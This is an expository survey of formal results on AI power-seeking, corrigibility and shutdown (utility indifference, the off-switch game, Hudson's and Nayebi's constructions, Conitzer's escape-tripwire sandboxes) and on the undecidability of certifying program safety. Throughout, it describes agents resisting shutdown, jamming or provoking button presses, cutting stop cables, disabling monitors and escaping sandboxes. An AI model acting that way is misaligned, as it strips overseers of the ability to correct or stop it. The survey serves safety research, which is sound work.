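In Pac-Man, swapping the ghost and the cherry is enough. An agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state, so shutdown usually counts as a single ending too, and most arrangements favour avoiding it.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

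POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and E averages over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and the reward at each step counts γ times as much as the reward at the step before. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. The power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards, if the agent can either stay in the state or move to one other state and stay there.

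The result depends on the agent being patient. If each branch started with its own passage, an agent that cared only about the next step would compare the rewards of the two passages and be equally likely to take either. Turner and colleagues also give an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average of how much the agent can gain across reward functions, and an action can raise that average without being the best action for most of them. They conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

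### Decision rules that are not optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision rule takes some parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. Suppose that each parameter setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and that no two of these settings share a rearrangement. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

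In Pac-Man, an agent that maximises its reward is retargetable from the ghost to the fruit. So is a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1, but a rule that always picks the ghost is not. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent chooses among five actions by taking the first one with the highest reward. At least four times as many arrangements of the rewards make it choose another action as make it go down.

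An agent that picks an ending at random also meets the condition, and avoids the ghost two times in three. It has no goal, so "tends to seek power" can describe little more than the number of available outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli's more interesting case is a training process, with the reward function as its parameter and the trained agent as its output. They speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want to use them for many tasks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the theorem covers more decision rules than before, but still describes a tendency across possible goals and not the behaviour of any particular agent.

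### How the count depends on the description

The number of endings depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If the game shows one of three screens when the ghost catches Pac-Man, and each screen has its own reward, there are five endings instead of three. The ghost's branch is then optimal three times in five, even though nothing important about the game has changed.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on this. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One response is to accept this, in which case developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same, but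 then the fact that shutdown is a single state gives no reason to expect agents to avoid it.

The theorem can still be true if this objection is right, but counting states reveals little about an agent's likely goals unless there is some reason to treat those states as equally likely to matter to the agent. A real goal usually concerns a feature that many states share, such as whether the parcel arrived. Anyone who uses the theorem to predict an agent's behaviour therefore has to justify the modeller's list of states as well as the claim that the agent can plan.

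### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has random desires, but he disputes that such desires favour power. Turner and colleagues add up rewards for separate states, whereas Gallow assigns a value to each complete way the world might turn out, including which choices Sia makes. He assumes that these values are independent and symmetrically distributed around the same average. In a one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one is seizing resources and the other is dancing.

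Gallow finds three biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable consequences if the values all follow the same bell curve. The expected utility of an uncertain act averages many values, so it is usually middling, while a predictable act is more likely to be very good or very bad. Gallow doubts that this bias favours self-improvement, because self-improvement could make Sia's future choices harder to predict.

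She is also biased towards acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes whose values come from the same distribution, and each day she can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next. Taking the first prize is best only one time in ten.

The third bias is towards keeping her own desires. If she keeps them, she can later choose between two prizes, but if she changes them, her new self will always pick the first. As in the Pac-Man calculation, keeping them is better if either of two values exceeds a third, which happens two times in three when all three come from the same distribution.

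However, keeping options open can conflict with staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If her desires are chosen at random, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices. In an online discussion, Gallow added that the biases can also conflict with each other. More plans may begin with seizing power, but those plans leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger.

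Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original argument. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, although he doubts that money pumps would force it to. Its utility function is random, in that no outcome is favoured in advance and every range of utilities has nonzero probability. The agent is never indifferent between all outcomes. He defines power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about.

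If one choice makes available every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to take the first choice. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent takes the first choice with probability 1. Tarsney applies this to survival. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it faces a single lottery, while a living agent could arguably get the same lottery by doing nothing.

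Gallow would reject that last step, because he allows Sia to care about whether she is alive. Doing nothing while alive then counts as a different outcome from being dead, so survival doesn't just add to her options. The disagreement is about which differences an unknown agent might care about, and the mathematics can't settle it.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and two choices. The first choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 expects 1 from the first choice and 4/5 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 1/2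 from the first and 3/5 from the second. Which choice is more common depends on how many agents value two outcomes and how many value only one, which we can't determine without knowing something about their goals.

The ranking is clearer at the extreme, because absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent Tarsney considers. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good. His results are therefore more informative about an agent with a real chance of taking over than about one in a world of many competitors, where grabbing power has large downsides and rarely succeeds. An agent can also have absolute power without reducing anyone else's. For example, if everyone at a table would happily accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings, each person has absolute power over the toppings.

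### From most reward functions to trained systems

Developers don't pick goals at random, so a theorem about most goals predicts a trained agent's behaviour only with a further assumption about training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to narrow this gap in 2023 by considering only goals consistent with an agent's training. *The Veto Variable* points out that this replaces one idealisation with another. Krakovna and Kramar no longer require the agent to be optimal, but they assume that it acquires some goal compatible with its training, and they reason about what such goals would favour.

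Thorstad argues that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about what the agent will do. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. He also thinks an imperfectly trained superintelligent agent would reliably learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being shut down. His argument against counting rearrangements doesn't establish this claim about how training works.

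He also separates several claims that the original argument treats as one. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he values other things too. So showing that power is useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to be in the best possible position to save the whales is seeking power in Turner's sense. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic question of what it means for power to "promote" a goal. It finds problems with using either of the two main philosophical accounts, in terms of probability and of fit, to argue that such agents are dangerous.

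Turner has become a sharp critic of how people use the theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) mainly attacks a different counting argument, that training will probably produce scheming AI systems because more possible schemers than honest systems would score well. But he also describes his own two papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

Turner's example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the other problems wrong. Trained networks nevertheless do well on new problems, because training doesn't select at random from the functions that fit. A defender of counting replied that we should count settings of the network's parameters instead, since many settings can produce the same function. Turner agrees that this would be more relevant, but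 says that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them.

He also rejects the assumption that a trained agent's goal is to get reward. In the reinforcement learning methods he discusses, reward determines how strongly each update changes the network. The network may learn to do things that earned reward in training without having reward as its goal. So a theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions doesn't directly describe the goals most trained networks will have, even if its proof is correct.

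In an earlier online exchange, one researcher had criticised the use of optimal policies, arguing that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would take infinite computation and so has little in common with ordinary skill. Turner first defended it as a useful simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow, but later wrote that the critic had been right. He still thinks the theorems may apply to an agent that plans internally using a utility function over its own representation of the world. He also remains worried about people who deliberately turn AI systems into agents and put them to work on large-scale projects.

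## Whether an agent can be proved to accept shutdown and correction

If a capable agent may come to value staying in operation, its developers would like a proof that it will let them switch it off anyway. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, modification or shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The developers have a utility function N, their first and possibly flawed attempt to write down what they want. They need to turn it into a utility function that meets five conditions:

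1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the third of the five requirements, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down.

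### Compensating the agent for shutdown

One simple design uses N until someone presses the button and then switches to S, a utility function that rewards shutting down. Suppose that a normal day is worth 10 to the delivery cart, a shutdown is worth 4, and there is an even chance that the dispatcher presses the button. The cart's expected utility is 7. If jamming the button guarantees a normal day but lowers the cart's utility by 1, its expected utility rises to 9, so it jams the button. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 creates the opposite incentive. The cart's expected utility is now 15 if it behaves normally and 20 if it drives so dangerously that the dispatcher is sure to press the button. Setting the value of shutdown to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while a normal day is also worth 10.

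Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference keeps the two sides balanced. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent gets S plus a compensation of

f(a) = E[N | button not pressed; a] − E[S | button pressed; a].

For the cart, this is 10 − 4 = 6, so a shutdown is also worth 10. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent then shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not accept any loss, however small, to make a press more or less likely. Until someone presses it, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises N and is certain that nobody will press the button.

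That false certainty gives the agent a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10, and the compensation gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. So it builds the arm, which violates the third condition. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle a device that presses the button after good news, which violates the second. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical actions might fix this.

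They were less hopeful about successors. Suppose the cart builds a helper, and fitting it with a stop receiver would lower the cart's utility by 0.01. S assigns −1,000,000 to any shutdown that leaves the helper running. But the compensation is designed to rise by the same million if the receiver is missing, so the penalty has no effect, and the cart leaves the receiver out to avoid losing the 0.01.

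### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. Only the human knows. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Because the robot is uncertain about what the human wants, it can learn something when the human tries to switch it off.

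Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.6 to its planned action being worth +10 and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A faultless human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

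The result depends on a link between the human's choice and the value of the action. If the switch shut the robot down at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would act at once.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε.

This falls to 2 at ε = 0.4, and beyond that point the robot does better by bypassing the human. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability q, waiting is worth 10(q − ε) and acting is worth 10(2q − 1). It prefers to wait only if ε is less than 1 − q, so the human must err less often than the robot expects to err by acting. A robot that is 99 percent sure defers only to a human who errs less than 1 percent of the time, and a completely certain robot defers only to a human who never errs.

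Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot is sometimes right to refuse shutdown. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler travelling alone switch it off. But a robot that is confident and mistaken will also refuse its developers, just when they most need to shut it down. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot has a different problem, because it asks for permission so often that it is of little use.

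Training data can also make people look less reliable than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a person who must choose between two options they find incomparable will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently the next time. A robot that overestimates ε for this reason will defer less.

The theorem also assumes that the robot is already trying to maximise what the human really wants. Soares and colleagues had described an agent with a different goal, which is to maximise people's "internal satisfaction", and which is unsure how to do it. This agent would be willing to learn whether people respond better to opiates or stimulants, but it would resist attempts to stop it from drugging them.

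### Why the button matters to an agent with ordinary preferences

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how general the difficulty is. Suppose the dispatcher will press the button with probability 0.5 if the cart leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it interferes, and 0.9 if it provokes a press. Let U be what the cart expects to happen if nobody presses the button, and P what it expects if somebody does. Thornley's first theorem is that the cart will interfere if it prefers U to P and provoke a press if it prefers P to U.

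The theorem requires no utility function. Thorstad lists its six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of something it likes better.
- Shifting probability between outcomes that it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
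- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows.

The last assumption implies that the cart's three options differ only in how likely they make U and P. The third assumption implies that the cart takes the option that makes its favourite most likely.

As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* summarises it, the second theorem is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer U to P or P to U. If an agent with complete preferences prefers neither, it must be exactly indifferent between them, and any small improvement to either would end that indifference.

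A third theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. Suppose the cart earns 1 point per step while it runs and nothing after a shutdown. If it values each step at 90 percent of the one before, its future is worth 10 points, and it will give up as much as 1 point to remove a 10 percent risk of shutdown. At 99 percent, its future is worth 100 points, and it will give up as much as 10 points to remove the same risk.

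Thorstad accepts the proof of the first theorem but doubts that it shows much about an agent that someone has asked to shut down. When he tells his dog to drop something, the dog obeys, even if it would have preferred to eat the thing had he not asked. An agent might likewise take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and so prefer P. Or it might care about obeying requests, in which case the sixth assumption is false.

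Both possibilities require the agent to have learned to care about what people want. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an agent to be averse to manipulating its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment and still heed an emphatic warning about a catastrophe. They disagree about training, so a theorem that takes the agent's preferences as given can't settle the question.

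### Having no preference about when to stop

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. The agent has preferences between histories of the same length, but none between histories of different lengths. Such a cart would rather deliver eleven parcels in a day than ten, but it has no preference between any one-day history and any two-day history. Slightly improving one of the two histories doesn't create a preference, as with the album and the Fabergé egg, so the first theorem no longer implies that the cart has a reason to touch the button.

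Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave like this in small grid-shaped worlds. They scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in the time it had. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

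But an agent can count as fully useful under this definition and still collect much less than it could. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or ten if it presses a button that delays its shutdown. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 5.5 coins. An ordinary agent always presses it and gets 10, yet both count as fully useful. Thorstad points out that this loss can be arbitrarily large. Part of it is intended, since people may not want an agent to delay its own shutdown, but it is a drawback when they want the agent to keep going, for instance by recharging its battery. Neutrality is also different from obedience, because the neutral agent still delays its shutdown half the time when it can do so without giving anything up.

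*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) adds the objection that such an agent plans for each length as if that length were certain, so it gives full weight to histories in which it keeps running after a shutdown command, however unlikely they are.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's alternative takes almost any goal and constructs a corrigible version of it. The agent first gets the ability to refuse updates to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on blocking them in any other way. The new goal rewards each action as though the agent were going to refuse updates, and adds a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them:

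reward = value of the action under the old goal if the agent refuses + δ if it accepts.

The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action, and it gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by keeping its goal.

Suppose the cart can drive straight to its destination, past a spot where a shutdown signal may reach it, or first take a detour to disable the signal. With δ = 1, the values might be:

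| Action | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, refusing shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Straight on, accepting shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Detour, refusing shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accepting shutdown | 9 | 10 |

Under the old goal, the cart drives straight on and ignores the signal. If the developers forbid it to refuse, it takes the detour, because 9 is more than 5. Under the new goal, it drives straight on and accepts shutdown.

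Hudson proves that the construction works for any goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The new agent's best actions are the same whether or not its goal is guaranteed to survive updates. Until the first update signal arrives, the new agent also performs as well on the old goal as the original agent would, provided that an action's effects don't depend on the goal behind it.

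The guarantee covers only updates sent through channels that the developers have designated. It also doesn't rule out blocking updates when this has no downside for the agent. Hudson therefore advises designing the channels so that disrupting them sets the agent back at least slightly. More seriously, the agent gives no weight to whether people can still reach it. If the shortest route runs over the cable to the stop lamp, the cart will cut the cable. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, but the new goal rewards neither.

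Hudson trained 64 agents this way in a small grid world. They accepted shutdown in 89 percent of runs, about as often as the signal came, while agents trained by four other methods did so in no more than 10 percent. In a second test, where picking certain fruit triggered an update, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as Hudson's method, although it led some agents to neglect other fruit and seek out the updates. Hudson also described the new goal to language models in a prompt, which cut the rate at which they disabled a monitor from 73 to 1 percent.

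### Ranking obedience above the task

Another approach is to make obedience more important than anything the agent could gain from its task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* explains why adding a fixed value for shutdown to the value of the task isn't enough. A fixed value affects the agent's choice in the same way whether people have asked it to stop or to continue, so the value must depend on the instruction. The paper also gives the instruction lexical priority, which means the agent considers the task only when choosing between equally obedient options.

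Soares and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that an agent giving absolute priority to preserving its shutdown behaviour might use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent a weighted sum of five utilities. From most to least heavily weighted, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The task utility has fixed upper and lower limits, so finite weights are enough to keep it from outweighing the others. For example, if it lies between −10 and 10, and the agent gains 100 by waiting and loses 100 by acting without approval, no success at the task can make up the difference. The off-switch utility compares the state of the switch with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing,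 so the agent gains nothing extra by endlessly securing the switch.

For a one-round version of the off-switch game, Nayebi proves that the best policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and pursues the task only within those limits. This holds even if the human often makes mistakes, which was not guaranteed in the original game. However, the theorem comes close to restating its assumptions, since the most heavily weighted utility rewards the agent for waiting and the rules of the game force it to stop when the human says so. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, for instance if the human approves harmful actions.

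Nayebi extends the theorem to many rounds and to agents that have learned the five utilities imperfectly, but only under restrictive conditions. Three safety margins, calculated from the weights, must each exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward in a round, where γ is the discount rate. The smallest margin is at most α₄, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while the required order and spacing of the weights make the largest reward more than 4.5 times α₄. γ must therefore be below 0.1, so the theorem covers only agents that value each round at less than a tenth of the one before. For these agents, the bound on the probability of failure also grows more than tenfold with every extra round. Over ten rounds, it multiplies the agent's errors by more than a billion, so it guarantees something only if those errors are extremely small.

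### Making shutdown the goal

An agent that wants to be shut down has no reason to resist. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) recounts that researchers showed in 2016 how to create one by making every reward negative except for a reward of 0 after shutdown. But such an agent shuts itself down immediately and does no useful work. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest using this behaviour as a tripwire. An agent that learns how to escape human control would use that ability to shut down instead of harming anyone.

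*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a design with two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other. The agent starts in the inner one. Its main goal is to be shut down, and its second goal is to do its task. The shutdown button is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one, which is as strong as the developers can make it. The developers make the inner sandbox weak so that an agent with any dangerous ability can get out quickly. For example, they could set up a website that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits, so an agent that gained free access to the web could stop itself at once. An agent without such abilities can't reach the button, so it does its task.

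Conitzer offers an informal theorem about this design. It represents an AI system by a list of scores, one for each capability. For every dangerous list c, there must be another list a, lower in every score, such that:

- any system with scores of at least a can get out of the inner sandbox;
- the developers finish testing some system between a and c before they try anything stronger;
- that system immediately gets out and presses the button;
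- the developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all this holds, nobody ever builds a system with capabilities c, because development would have stopped earlier.

The proof is trivial, and Conitzer presents the theorem mainly as a way of making the assumptions explicit. The third assumption is that the agent pursues the goal it was meant to have. The fourth is about people, who may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Even a design that works could cause trouble if society came to depend on an agent that eventually reached its shutdown button. An older worry is that such an agent would do damage to make people shut it down, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious.

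### Agents that build other agents

Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to make its successors obey, and the newer results deal with successors largely by assumption. Hudson lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates, so it loses nothing by creating corrigible ones. A penalty larger than any possible gain deters it from creating incorrigible ones. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that would create incorrigible agents. For the near future, Hudson suggests approximating that list with the actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

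Nayebi's game defines the action that creates a new agent so that the new agent always inherits the five utilities. If an attacker overwrites those utilities, no general procedure can decide whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave. Conitzer counts the ability to release further AI systems as dangerous, so the agent is supposed to shut down before it acquires that ability. If the agent does acquire it, its goal of being shut down gives it a motive to release other systems, because they could make sure that it stays off.

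An agent that designs a more capable successor from scratch has to judge for itself whether the new design is corrigible, and none of these theorems shows that it can. If the agent requires a proof, and the successor will also act on proofs, the agent faces the Löbian obstacle again.

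## Undecidability: why no test can certify every program

An agent that must approve a successor, or a developer with a new design, would benefit from an automatic test that correctly classifies any program as safe or unsafe. No such test can exist, because it would solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually finishes or runs forever. Suppose a program D could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the code of any program p and uses D to check whether p halts when given its own code. If D outputs yes, G runs forever, and if D outputs no, G stops at once. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of what D outputs, so no such D can exist.

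A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program eventually halts, is undecidable. If a program halts, we can confirm this by running it and waiting, but no amount of waiting confirms that a program will run forever. If some procedure could confirm every case of running forever, we could run it alongside the program until either the program halted or the procedure confirmed that it never would. This would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

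### From halting to harm

Suppose the delivery cart has a computer with unlimited memory instead of a table of actions. For any program T and input I, an engineer can write this controller:

1. Keep the motors off and run T on I.
2. If T finishes, drive right until the cart goes down the stairs.

T can do no harm while the motors are off, so the cart goes down the stairs exactly when T halts on I. A perfect safety test would therefore reveal whether T halts on I. Since the engineer can write such a controller for every T and I, the test would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

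Henry Gordon Rice extended this argument in the early 1950s. His theorem covers semantic properties, which depend on what a program does and not on how its code is written. For any such property that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly decide whether every given program has it.

An idle program runs forever and does nothing. Suppose it has the property, as it does when the property is "never goes down the stairs", and some other program q lacks it. The engineer writes a program that silently runs T on I and then behaves like q. This program has the property exactly when T never halts on I. If the idle program lacks the property, the engineer instead chooses a q that has it.

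Whether a program's code contains a command to drive right is a syntactic property that a computer can easily check. But low regret is a semantic property, because it depends on how the program behaves, so no general procedure can decide which programs satisfy the condition of the world-model theorems.

### Containing a superintelligent machine

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the reduction to advanced AI. They define a superintelligent machine as a programmable machine that receives the state of the world as input, acts on the world, and can run any program. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. They assume that its programming language includes an explicit operation that harms humans. A control strategy would then have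 to solve the halting problem, so they conclude that containment is uncomputable.

The conclusion depends heavily on these definitions. A strategy that blocks every harmful action and a few harmless ones does not count as containment. The definition of superintelligence requires little intelligence, since an ordinary computer with sensors, a dangerous motor and unlimited memory would meet it.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that developers want to know about a particular program, not all programs. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues try to apply the general result to a particular machine by assuming that it can run arbitrary programs, but CSER replies that designers could build an AI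 that doesn't.

Even a machine that can run arbitrary programs may be safe if it can't freely turn their results into actions. If a separate circuit cuts the cart's motor whenever the controller signals it to drive right from square 3, the controller can run any program without sending the cart down the stairs. This works because the dangerous action is easy to recognise. A circuit that prevents harm in general is much harder to design.

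### What evidence can confirm

A checker might be able to confirm some requirements even if it can't decide them. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies checkers that must support each verdict with evidence that a machine can verify in finite time. He considers three requirements:

- The program never performs a forbidden operation.
- Its published output is the same for either value of a secret bit.
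- It eventually answers every request.

A checker can confirm any violation of the first requirement by running the program until the forbidden operation occurs, but it can't confirm every case of compliance. For the other two requirements, it can't confirm every violation either. Two outputs that agree so far may later differ, and one that seems to have stopped early may only be slow. Likewise, an unanswered request may still get an answer.

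In general, evidence can confirm that a program meets a requirement on its visible behaviour only if some finite record of what it has done is enough to establish this, regardless of what it does next. Such a record can confirm "sends a signed report before it first moves", but not "never goes down the stairs", because the program could still go down them later.

A short program illustrates the problem. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still open in November 2026. It passes every practical test, since no counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸.

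Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given checker will fail to certify. The program searches for evidence that would make the checker certify it as safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. A checker that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. Its code is longer than the checker's by only a fixed amount. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses a different method to prove a similar result, that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case of sufficiently high complexity. It recommends that each case come with its own certificate.

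Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. In Pérez-Acle's simulation of 2.2 million random programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. However, random instructions are a poor model of code written by a capable agent, especially one that knows about the test.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

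Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply a similar argument to an AI system that checks programs and may answer "don't know". They define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trusts it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a task, the system has a non-zero chance of solving it.

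Provably, no system can be accurate, be trusted to be accurate, and solve every problem that people can solve. In the simplest case, the system A always finishes, and the task is to decide whether a certain program halts. The program runs A on its own code, then runs forever if A answers "halts" and halts otherwise. If A is accurate, it can't answer "halts", because that would make the answer wrong, so the program halts. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program halts, but A can't give that answer. The same argument works for deciding whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A doesn't enter one itself.

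Allowing some error doesn't remove the problem. Suppose A may answer at random, and its probability of answering "halts" need only be within 0.25 of the program's real probability of halting. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that halts with at least 99 percent probability, yet A must always answer "don't know" when given it.

People succeed here because they have an extra premise, that A is accurate, and their proof fails if that premise is false. A could itself prove that the program halts if A is accurate. Peano arithmetic is in a similar position, since it can't prove its own consistency. If someone wrote a program that ran forever whenever a particular person certified it, that person would be in the same position as A.

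Panigrahy and Sharan's definition requires a system to match people on every task, including tasks built from the system's own code. They don't claim that human reasoning is superior overall. A system could fail this standard and still verify ordinary software far better than any person.

### Rejecting some safe programs

The main reply to all these results is that developers can write a program together with a proof that it is safe. As with proofs for self-modification, a checker that requires such proofs will reject some safe programs.

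Pérez-Acle states exactly when this is good enough. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the set of programs that the checker must accept to be useful. A checker that always reaches a verdict can accept every program in O and no unsafe program if and only if there is a decidable set A with O ⊆ A ⊆ P. For the cart, A might contain every controller whose code has no command to drive right from square 3. This set excludes a safe controller that has such a command in code that never runs.

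A crude rule can reject many safe programs. In an exhaustive count of small finite models, a rule that forbade any trace of the dangerous operation accepted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. Better methods reject far fewer. They correctly determined whether a program was safe for 98.2 percent of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. The theorems don't establish whether O can include highly capable agents, which is the question that matters for AI safety.

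### Agents built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume a judge, a computable function that approves or rejects any output for a given input. They call a system aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide this for arbitrary systems. They therefore suggest starting with a finite set of components proven to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment, which still allows infinitely many systems.

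They also want every system to halt within a limited number of steps, as an ordinary feed-forward neural network does. If the network's input has L bits, a tester can in principle run the judge on its output for all 2ᴸ inputs. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output as the network produces it, and replace any rejected output with an approved one.

A language model halts if it has a limit on the length of its answers, but an agent that keeps calling the model may never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state. They also suggest subtracting a penalty that grows with time from the agent's utility, although this guarantees halting only if the agent maximises that utility. They acknowledge that an agent that halts can still be misaligned.

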